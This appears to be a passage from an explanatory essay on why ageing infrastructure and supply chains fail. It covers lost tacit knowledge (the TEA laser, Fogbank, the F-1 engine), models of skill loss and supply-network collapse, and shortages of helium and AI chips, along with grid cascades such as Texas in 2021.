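SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project (Phase 1)* (2025) schedules the subway replacement for September 2027 to February 2030. The whole project, including the street lines, is due to finish in 2034 at a cost of $700 million. The agency will try the new equipment first on street tracks that have no automatic control today, where it expects the risk to be lower. If the subway replacement stays on schedule, the old system will have run for about 32 years, at least seven years longer than intended.

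### The case for leaving old equipment alone

Decades of use have exposed many of the design faults in old equipment, and its technicians know how it usually fails. Replacing it is disruptive because an air traffic facility cannot simply close during the work. A standalone machine that staff update by disk is also hard to attack over the internet.

That last advantage does not extend to air traffic control as a whole. An inspector general's audit of the FAA's 45 high-impact systems found that the agency had not put basic security controls in place, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* (2026). The FAA replied that it would have to heavily modify or replace many existing systems to meet the requirements. A good reliability record from years when spares were plentiful is also weak evidence of how reliable a system will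 be after they run out.

Replacing old equipment is also risky, though. On 13 November 2026, work on a single communications link stopped departures across the United States. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the contractor L3Harris was replacing a copper line at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, because it was due to be discontinued. The FAA described the job as routine and separate from its modernisation programme. Older equipment on the network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The problem spread to 17 of the 22 regional control centres, and normal traffic did not resume until 8:15 that evening, nearly five hours after the trouble began. Enough radio and radar kept working for about 3,500 aircraft already in the air to land safely.

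The FAA and its contractor, L3Harris, disagree about the cause. "We had a bad installation," Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December, as quoted in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). He said the technician had gone ahead without knowing about a defect in the new fibre line. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Duffy has asked for an independent investigation.

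In both accounts, new equipment triggered a failure that old equipment then spread. The link could not have stayed as it was for long, because the copper line was going out of service. The FAA has since disabled the function involved on more than 60 similar routers and suspended further installations, so some of its oldest connections will probably stay in use longer.

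## When no one knows how to make the part again

When a manufacturer stops selling a part, somebody can usually still make it for an owner willing to pay. Sometimes nobody can, because the people who knew how have retired and their records are not enough for anyone else to follow. The owner then has to pay for research, which may take years and may fail. A last-time buy only postpones this problem, and the longer the stock lasts, the fewer of the original workers will be left to ask.

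### Lasers that would not work

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not written down, often because they can't. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the sociologist Harry Collins later studied how such knowledge passes between laboratories.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built one before could put together the simpler version in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

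Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked at one. One visit was often not enough, and visitors who went home and failed had to call again. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

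Collins described one cause of these failures in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A circuit diagram shows which components to connect but not where to put them. People working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and could copy the frame without knowing why it mattered.

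Builders also sometimes worked hard on details that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on the shape of its electrodes as a set of equations and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. Elsewhere in Britain, a laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. The original builders did not fully understand their own device, so they could not have written complete instructions.

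Some scientists also kept quiet because their laboratories were competing with each other. They answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The published articles therefore left out some ordinary information that somebody could have written down. A firm closing a production line can pay its workers to record that kind of information, but they can't record a detail whose importance nobody has noticed.

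Such gaps can last for decades. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away, about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurement in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not been passed on.

### Fogbank

Unlike the laser builders, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, had almost no experienced people to call when it needed to make a secret material known as Fogbank again. A warhead is not an automated control system, but the case is unusually well documented, and any part whose production has stopped for years could pose the same problem.

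According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. After production ended, workers dismantled all the facilities except a small pilot plant. When NNSA began a programme in 2000 to extend the warhead's life, it had few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left.

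NNSA recognised the danger at once and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years to relearn the process, and to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered a substitute that would be cheaper and easier to make.

Little of this went to plan. The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons programmes after 2003, then restored some of it in 2004. It dropped the substitute material at the start, partly because the Navy preferred one with a record in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again.

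In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, in an effort called "Code Blue", but could not fix the problems in time.

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*, which summarises the article, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new plant's product was purer than the original. But the warhead needed one of the old impurities, which the records had not identified as a requirement, so engineers following them had no reason to preserve it. They changed the process to restore the impurity, and NNSA recertified the process in 2008.

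NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. According to GAO, the problems cost an extra $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all
- $24 million to keep the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby

NNSA spent part of the standby money on maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble, to avoid losing their knowledge too while it was still recovering knowledge it had lost earlier.

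GAO put most of the blame on management, noting that the factory's late opening matched the programme's one-year delay almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's report as evidence that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce. GAO's dates support that reading, although the Center had an interest in it because it was arguing against politicians who cited Fogbank as a reason to build new weapons and facilities. Still, a late factory does much less harm if its staff already know the process. In answers published by the Center, NNSA said it had resolved all the production issues and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

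### Can a technology be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, published some years before NNSA tried to restart Fogbank production, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that a whole technology could be lost through disuse. They drew on the history of nuclear weapons and interviews with their designers. Designers rely on judgement they acquire by working with experienced colleagues. If design work stops and nobody trains successors, that judgement disappears when the last designers die. The documents survive, but a later team would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it, and in this qualified sense nuclear weapons would have been uninvented.

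One of their historical examples is the first Soviet atomic bomb. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design from spies, yet they needed about four years after the war to test their own bomb. This is imperfect evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because producing the nuclear material took much of that time.

Supporters of disarmament have since taken up the idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the unravelling of the institutions and materials that weapons programmes depend on.

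The main objection is that rebuilding something is easier than inventing it, because the rebuilders know it can be done. They can persist through failures that might have made the inventors give up, and sponsors are more willing to pay. They may also have better computers and instruments. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that humanity cannot unlearn how to build nuclear weapons. Ford, in a paper quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, allowed that Schell might be right but warned that relearning weapons design after a long gap can be extremely hard.

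The history of the TEA laser partly supports both sides. Its Canadian inventors went ahead despite being told that the principle could not work. Most British scientists heard of their success from a short note in *New Scientist*, and eighteen months later seven British laboratories had built the laser or were trying to. The news gave them a reason to try, but they still needed help from someone with a working laser.

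Knowing that Fogbank had been made before did some harm. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption. It still made that assumption about Fogbank, and stopped work on a substitute for seven years.

NNSA eventually recovered the process, which suggests that a determined, well-funded owner can often relearn a lost skill. But it took about eight years from the start of the programme. In the invented camera network, where 4% of the control boards fail each year once the spares are gone, an eight-year wait would leave no more than about 360 of the 500 posts working.

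### Drawings of the F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. NASA kept the rocket's drawings on microfilm, despite a popular story that it lost them. In *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 "moon rocket" engine back to life* (2013), Lee Hutchinson of Ars Technica reported what a later generation could learn from such records.

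A group of young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted to know whether the F-1 engine could be useful in a new rocket. They had plenty of documents, but workers in the 1960s had built each engine largely by hand, adjusting parts without recording every change, so each finished engine differed slightly from the drawings. The engineers took apart a stored engine, scanned its parts and made computer models of them. In January 2013 they test-fired an F-1 gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps.

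Drawings record shapes, dimensions and materials well, but they are much worse at recording how a welder kept a large part from warping, or why somebody on the shop floor moved a bracket. The Marshall engineers could recover some of this because they had real engines to examine. But a finished part does not always show how it was made, and an engine with thousands of welds does not show which ones were difficult.

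Engineers didn't need to recover every old skill to revive the F-1 rocket engine. Companies that proposed a modern version planned to replace many of the hand-welded pieces with fewer parts made by newer methods. This supports the optimists, since a manufacturer that can reach the same performance with a new method doesn't need to relearn the original one. But NASA never ordered the new engine, so nobody has shown that the plan would have worked. The 2013 test showed only that engineers could get an old component running again.

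### Henrich's model of lost skills

Skills can also decline while people are still practising them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few may do better by luck or experiment.

Two quantities determine what happens. The loss in copying, a, is how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill. The variation among learners, b, is how widely their results are spread. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. The calculation then has two steps:

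- the best of N learners is, on average, b ln N above the average learner
- people who copy that best learner fall short of them by a − 0.577b on average

Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill declines if N is below the value that makes this zero:

critical N = exp(a/b − 0.577)

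The critical number is about 616 learners for a skill with a/b = 7 and about 4,550 for a harder one with a/b = 9. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the number by 2.7, so a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first. With ten learners, a skill lasts only if a/b is below about 2.9.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Bone tools had disappeared from Tasmania's archaeological record several thousand years after the separation. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few learners to sustain the more difficult skills.

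The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed this in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends mainly on their environment and way of life, and that the Tasmanians' tools suited their conditions. On this view, they lacked the missing tools because they had little need of them, not because they had failed to pass on how to make them.

Krist Vaesen and three co-authors made a broader critique in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They pointed out that people in traditional societies often learn crafts from their parents or other relatives, not from the most skilled person in the population. They also questioned whether Tasmanians had ever possessed many of the things they were said to have lost.

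Some evidence from outside Tasmania supports Henrich's model. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies in 2010 and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But ten societies is a small sample, and the Tasmanian evidence is too contested to establish the model by itself.

The dispute about Tasmania matters less for a factory, where managers can choose who trains the apprentices. Factories also have drawings, gauges and tests, which reduce the loss in copying, so a small workshop can maintain skills that would otherwise need hundreds of learners. Nobody has measured a and b for a trade such as circuit-board repair, and the critical numbers are not staffing targets. But the model gives a reason to worry about trades with very few apprentices, even when every retiring expert trains a replacement.

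### Forgetting at Lockheed

Economists have measured how quickly a working factory loses know-how. The American economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). Aircraft makers expect each plane to take less labour than the last as workers gain experience, and at first the TriStar did. Then demand fell in the mid-1970s, Lockheed cut production, and the labour needed for each plane rose.

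An ordinary learning curve can't explain the increase, because it measures experience as the total number of planes built so far, which never falls. Benkard allowed experience to fade and estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of it each month. After a year without production, 61% would be left (0.96^12), and after five years, 9%. The factory had stayed open and all the drawings were still there, but layoffs and job changes had taken experienced people away from the tasks they knew.

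The rate of forgetting will differ in other industries. In 2007, Peter Thompson re-examined records from American wartime shipyards and found much slower forgetting than an earlier study of the same yards had reported. Benkard also measured hours of labour, not whether Lockheed could still build the plane. A factory that has forgotten 40% of its experience builds aircraft more slowly and at greater cost, but it can still build them.

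### Ways to keep the knowledge

Written records are the cheapest remedy. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that American weapons laboratories had started a Knowledge Preservation Project because they feared that skills handed down since the Second World War were fading. Coggeshall (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*, described hundreds of boxes of notebooks, welding procedures and drawings from Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado. These records could save a future team years of work, but records alone may not be enough. The engineers who tried to remake Fogbank worked from historical records and still got the wrong product. Keeping samples of the finished part also helps, because a later team can compare its work with a part known to have worked. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reported in a magazine issue on knowledge that it now combines its archives with training.

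Another remedy is never to stop production. Making a few parts every year keeps the equipment running and gives experienced workers someone to teach. The parts are expensive, though, and a low rate preserves only a little experience. Take the maker of the camera network's control boards, which sells ten a year, and suppose that it forgets at Lockheed's rate. Its experience settles where a month's forgetting equals a month's production:

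0.04 × experience = 10 ÷ 12, so experience = about 21 boards

The company would end up with as much experience as a firm that had just built its first 21 boards, no matter how many thousands it made in its best years. That may be plenty for making a simple board, but it may be far too little for making a jet engine.

The maker could instead build 50 boards every five years. By the same calculation, its experience would fall to about five boards' worth before each new batch, so the first boards would be slow to make and more of them might be faulty. But the workers could do other jobs in between, and five years is short enough that some would probably still be there for the next batch. Carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan have long worked this way, rebuilding its main wooden buildings every twenty years, so a young carpenter can learn on one rebuilding and teach on the next.

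Periodic rebuilding also works as a test. Lost knowledge is a hidden fault, like the dead backup batteries in the camera posts, because nothing goes wrong until somebody tries to make the part. A trial batch every five years would reveal that a supplier had started delivering a purer ingredient, or that the only person who could adjust a machine had retired, while there was still time to respond. The trial has to resemble real production to be useful. NNSA's pilot plant had only a few machines. Its staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of Fogbank, but the problem that delayed the warhead became apparent only in the final batches from the new factory.

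## How one missing input stops many machines

A manufacturer with skilled workers and complete records still cannot make a part if one of its inputs does not arrive. If ticket gates, traffic signals and the camera network's control boards all use the same chip, their makers all have to stop when it runs out.

### Suppliers behind the suppliers

A manufacturer's first-tier suppliers sell to it directly, its second-tier suppliers sell to the first tier, and so on. If every product needs three inputs, each from a different firm, the manufacturer has 3 suppliers in the first tier, 9 in the second and 243 in the fifth, for a total of 363 across all five tiers.

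The board maker has contracts with only three of the companies in its supply chain. Those three have little reason to name their own suppliers, since the board maker might then buy from those suppliers directly. Any list would also go out of date whenever a company further back in the chain changed supplier.

Researchers find these links hard to trace. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) mapped supply links between Japanese firms using records from a credit-reporting agency, which asks firms to name their suppliers and customers. The average firm had about five suppliers, and the largest had thousands. The records left out foreign suppliers and how much each firm bought.

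### A model of supply networks

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) calculates how often production succeeds in such a network. Each product needs m inputs, each input has n possible suppliers, and each supply link works with probability x. A link may fail because of a strike, a lost shipment or a misunderstanding about the order. A firm can produce if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can also produce. Firms at the start of the supply chain need only standard goods that anyone can buy, so they can always produce.

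Suppose a share r of the firms in one tier can produce. For a firm that buys from them:

- a particular supplier delivers with probability xr
- all n suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − xr)^n
- all m inputs arrive with probability [1 − (1 − xr)^n]^m

The last line gives the share of buyers that can produce, which becomes r for the next tier. The calculation starts at the far end with r = 1.

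A product might need three inputs, each of which needs three inputs of its own, and so on through five tiers. If each link works 99% of the time and each input has one supplier, production needs all 363 links to work, and the chance of that is 0.99^363, or 2.6%. With two independent suppliers per input, production succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

The second supplier helps much less once links become less reliable:

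| Links that work | Output with five tiers | Output with unlimited tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 91% | 95% | 93% |
| 90% | 92% | 0 |
| 85% | 65% | 0 |
| 80% | 16% | 0 |

In the right-hand column, output falls abruptly from about 88% to zero when link reliability drops below about 90.4%. To find this threshold, look for a level of output that stays the same from tier to tier, so that r = [1 − (1 − xr)²]³. Writing u for xr turns this into:

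x = 1 ÷ [u²(2 − u)³]

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.904 at u = 0.8, where output is u ÷ x, or about 88%. If x is below 0.904, no level of output above zero can sustain itself. Each tier has slightly more failures than the tier that supplies it, and after enough tiers nobody can produce.

Real products have a limited number of tiers. With 90% reliable links, output is still 85% after 20 tiers and reaches almost zero only after about 35. For a product with five tiers, output falls steeply but gradually, from 92% to 16%, as link reliability drops from 90% to 80%.

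The sudden drop in output also depends on each firm needing several specially arranged inputs. Elliott and colleagues found that output declines smoothly if firms need only one such input, or if they can buy everything on an open market from whichever suppliers are still producing. Relying on a custom chip is therefore riskier than relying on a standard screw.

Car makers need many custom parts. In 1998, strikes at General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants, according to figures that Elliott and colleagues cite. The company's earnings fell by $2.83 billion.

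### Why firms spend too little on reliability

A firm can make its supply more reliable by finding extra suppliers, visiting suppliers' factories or asking about odd instructions before they cause a mistake. But it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the board maker could keep a second chip supplier ready for $50,000 a year. This would save the board maker an average of $40,000 a year in lost profit and its customers another $30,000. The arrangement is worth more than it costs, but the board maker would lose $10,000 a year by paying for it.

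The customers could pay more for reliable boards, but they would then have to check that the board maker was maintaining the second supplier, which is difficult from outside. Competition gives firms some reason to spend more, because a firm that keeps producing while its rivals cannot will take their customers. In the model, this incentive is not enough to make up for the benefits that firms ignore.

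Elliott and colleagues also found that, over a range of costs, firms' choices leave the supply network on the verge of collapse. When suppliers are very reliable, each firm can save money by taking fewer precautions, but the whole network becomes less reliable as other firms do the same. A planner responsible for the whole network would never stop there, since spending slightly more would make it much more reliable. In this state, the network can still withstand isolated accidents, but a small problem that affects every link, such as tighter credit, can halt production.

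The model is limited because it assumes that firms cannot replace a failed link in the short run, and its main version also assumes that all products are alike. Elliott and colleagues relaxed the second assumption and still found an abrupt fall. They also found that when one product is on the verge of such a fall, every product that depends on it is too.

### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-east Japan and caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Because the four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output, Carvalho and colleagues could study how the damage spread to firms elsewhere.

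They grouped firms outside the four prefectures by the number of supply links between them and the disaster area, and compared them with firms at least five links away. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was lower by:

- 3.8 percentage points for direct customers of firms in the disaster area
- 2.8 points for customers of those customers
- 2.1 points for firms four links away

Firms that sold to the disaster area also suffered. The pattern held in western Japan, which has a largely separate electricity grid and avoided the power shortages. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the real supply links with random ones, which is good evidence that the damage spread through the real links.

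Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. They calculated that the loss would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

The damage spread through several tiers of the supply chain, as the model of Elliott and colleagues would predict, but it weakened as it spread, and production did not collapse. Industrial output fell 13.4% in April 2011, but a year after the earthquake it was growing at its earlier rate. Carvalho and colleagues described the effect on the average firm as fairly small, since a firm's sales growth ordinarily varies by perhaps ten times as much.

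Substitution helps to explain this. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), an abstract of the same research, reports that firms with partners in the affected areas tended to form new trading links. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms switch inputs. At zero, firms use inputs in fixed proportions whatever their prices. Carvalho and colleagues estimated it at 1.18 over one year, so a 1% rise in one input's relative price cuts its relative use by about 1.2%. They cite estimates of 0.2 to 0.62 over a quarter and 4.7 to 8 over seven years. The studies cover different countries and kinds of input, but they suggest that firms have few alternatives in the first months and many more later.

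The earthquake only partly tests the cliff, because it did severe damage in one place, whereas the cliff appears when every link becomes a little less reliable at once. Short stoppages also may not show up in annual sales, because a factory that closes for a month may catch up by the end of the year.

### The chain behind an AI chip

AI companies train and run their models on specialised processors, most of them designed by Nvidia, which has other firms make them. Several stages of production have very few suppliers:

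| Input | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Print the circuit pattern on silicon | ASML, for the finest patterns |
| Leading chip factories | Make the processor | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor quickly | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory in one unit | Mainly TSMC |
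| Helium | Cools equipment and silicon, and reveals leaks | Mainly the United States and Qatar |

According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, the Dutch firm ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are the only ones that can print features smaller than 7 nanometres. The competing chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML for these machines because no other firm sells them.

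Several of these inputs were scarce in 2026 even without an accident. SK hynix placed a record $7.9 billion order for EUV machines in March, and Tom's Hardware described the memory market as severely constrained. Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, could not say whether his worst shortage was labour, processors or power, according to Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine*. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that the high cost of AI favours companies that can reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

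These shortages occur largely because demand grows faster than factories can expand. They still make the supply chain more fragile. If one of a buyer's two approved memory suppliers stops production, the other may have no spare capacity to replace it.

### The loss of Qatari helium

Helium is a by-product of natural gas. Chip factories use it to cool wafers (the silicon discs on which they make chips) and to find leaks in vacuum chambers. No other gas can replace it for either use. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025.

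In early March 2026, after Iranian strikes, QatarEnergy stopped production at its Ras Laffan complex. It declared force majeure, which releases a supplier from its contracts because of events beyond its control. Trade publications differ by about two days on the dates. Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, and Tom's Hardware both put the loss at about 30% of the world's helium supply.

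*A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) cites a New York Times report that strikes had damaged helium production lines that could take years to rebuild. Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) puts Qatar's share of helium supply at nearly a third, citing the US Geological Survey. The China sales head of VAT, a Swiss components firm, told Reuters that tight supply was already affecting production at his company and others.

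The largest chipmakers seemed better prepared. TSMC expected no notable impact, and SK hynix said it had enough stock and several suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Both companies had an interest in reassuring customers. They could outbid most other helium users, so some of the shortage probably fell on buyers with less money.

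Asian buyers turned to other producers. Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found from customs data that by July all three were getting more helium and similar gases from American suppliers than from those of any other country. Truthdig had quoted a former Oracle executive as saying that a whole supply chain goes down when one component becomes unavailable. Chipmaking needs helium, but the helium can come from countries other than Qatar. In the model, too, the number of inputs a product needs is separate from the number of suppliers each input has.

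Wang warned in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) that the switch had left Asian chipmakers too dependent on the United States. China had meanwhile restricted helium exports on 10 July to protect its own supply, according to Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (2026).

### Second suppliers, stocks and home production

A second supplier is useful only if it has spare capacity and the buyer has approved its product before the emergency. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned in March that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and approve new suppliers, which could take months. The war had also trapped about 200 specialised helium containers in the Strait of Hormuz, so a distributor that found another producer might still be unable to collect the gas.

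Buyers tend to return to relying on one source when supplies are plentiful. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). Each purchase may have made sense on price, but together they left Taiwan more dependent on Qatar than any other major buyer was.

Stocks give a buyer time to find another source. The camera network uses ten control boards a year, so a stock of 30 would last an average of three years. Even with no spares, a six-month halt in board production would leave only about five of the 500 posts out of service, but a city trying to install 500 new posts would have to stop work at once. A chip shortage likewise delays new AI data centres first, while existing ones keep running until their chips need replacing.

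Helium is harder to store than circuit boards because suppliers usually ship it as an extremely cold liquid that slowly boils away. Buyers also have to build stocks before a disruption, because the shortage gets worse if they all try to do so afterwards.

Producing a material at home protects a country from blockades and export bans, and China's restrictions show how a government can keep scarce material for domestic users. Home production is difficult for a country without the right resources. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies in 2022, South Korea tried to diversify its sources and develop domestic production, but it still got 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025.

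A new domestic chip factory removes only one foreign link from the supply chain. It still needs ASML's machines and imported materials, and its chips may have to go abroad for packaging. If the country shuts foreign suppliers out of its market to support the new factory, its supply will still be concentrated, but at home, where a single earthquake or strike could stop production.

### Two suppliers with one source

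Suppose the camera network's owner buys control boards from two makers, and each has a 1% chance of stopping production in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If both makers buy the same chip from one factory, which has its own 1% chance of stopping, the chance of losing both rises to about 1%, roughly a hundred times higher. Adding a third board maker that uses the same chip would hardly reduce that risk.

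The owner has contracts with two factories and perhaps years of prompt deliveries from both. The shared chip is a hidden fault, because it has no visible effect until the chip factory stops. To find it earlier, the owner can require each maker to name the sources of its critical components, then compare the lists. The makers may know only their direct suppliers, so the owner may have to ask suppliers further up the chain as well.

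The model's 99.9% success rate holds only if there are no such overlaps. With two suppliers for each of three inputs, the fifth tier alone would contain 7,776 separate firms. A specialised product rarely has that many possible suppliers, so different branches of a real network often lead back to the same few companies.

Marciniak points out that several competing AI models may likewise depend on one cloud provider or one supplier of processors. A government that bought automated systems from two AI companies, so that one could replace the other, might lose both if a single data centre failed. Even suppliers with nothing else in common often use the same electricity grid and communications network, and the grid and the network also depend on each other.

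## When power and communications fail

All 500 posts in the invented network depend on the same few providers for electricity, mobile phone connections and the correct time, so they are less independent than their separate radars, cameras and control boards suggest.

Suppose a network has 500 posts, and each loses power on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about five posts are without power on a typical day, and the chance of losing 20 or more on the same day is less than one in a million. If all the posts share one supply, they all have power on 99 days in 100 and all lose it on the other day. Average availability is 99% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the posts share a supply.

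Many mobile base stations and power grid instruments set their clocks by GPS satellites. In January 2016, some of those satellites broadcast a time that was off by about 13 microseconds, and the error set off hours of alarms in telecommunications equipment.

Electricity and communications also depend on each other. A grid's control centre reads measurements from substations and sends commands back over data links, and those links run on electricity. A failure can therefore go round in a loop:

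1. A power station stops, and part of a region goes dark.
2. Communications equipment there stops when its batteries run out.
3. The control centre loses contact with every substation that relied on that equipment, including some that still have power.
4. Operators cannot correct overloads at those substations, so more lines disconnect and the dark area grows.

A chain of failures like this, in which each one causes the next, is called a cascade.

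### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, the natural gas and electricity supplies depended on each other. Power stations burned gas from wells and processing plants, many of which ran on electricity from the grid. The fullest account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid (NERC).

Early on 15 February, during extreme cold, power stations were failing faster than ERCOT could make up the loss. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls. If it stays below a set limit for too long, power stations disconnect themselves to protect their machinery. ERCOT had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 megawatts (MW) of generation from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole grid. It ordered utilities to cut off customers,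 and the frequency recovered after more than four minutes below the limit. The cuts lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 people died during the cold spell, most of them from causes connected with the power cuts.

Some of the customers that lost power were supplying gas to the power stations. Utilities keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, that they protect from planned cuts, but most of the gas facilities that the investigators surveyed had no such protection. The state's application form excluded "field services", which may have put gas producers off applying. ERCOT had not foreseen the problem, since it only orders the cuts and the utilities carry them out.

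The loop made the crisis worse but did not start it. Across the affected states, freezing and other weather problems caused 58% of the fall in gas production. Loss of power caused 23.5%, or 21.5% according to another passage of the same report. Both figures include ordinary storm damage to power lines, and the investigators could not determine how much the planned cuts caused. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had failed or lost output before the planned cuts began.

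Each gas site protected from power cuts leaves fewer customers to share the next shortage. Texas utilities were already sparing hospitals and police stations, and they had to reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic emergency cuts. This left so few circuits that operators struggled to rotate the cuts, and some people had no power for as long as four days. A Texas law passed that June ordered officials to map the electricity supply chain and decide which gas sites were critical, but only sites that have prepared for severe weather can qualify.

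### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2010) models an extreme form of mutual dependence between two networks, which could be power stations and the computers that control them. Each node (a station or a computer) has a partner in the other network, and when either partner fails, so does the other. Any group of nodes cut off from the main cluster of its own network also fails.

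The cascade begins when some power stations fail at random. Their partner computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers then fail, and so do their partner power stations, which breaks up the power network further. This continues until there are no new failures.

Suppose that connections within each network are random, with an average of a per node, and that a share p of the nodes survives the initial failure. The share S still working at the end satisfies:

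- for a single network: S = p(1 − e^(−aS))
- for two networks that need each other: S = p(1 − e^(−aS))²

The term e^(−aS) is the chance that none of a node's connections leads to the main cluster. The second equation has a square because a node and its partner must both be connected to that cluster.

To find the threshold for the pair, write x for aS, which gives ap = x ÷ (1 − e^(−x))². The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554 at x = 1.256. Below that value, the only solution is S = 0. Even if nothing has failed yet, each of the two networks therefore needs an average of about 2.46 connections per node to hold together, while a single network needs only 1. (The paper's abstract prints 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554.)

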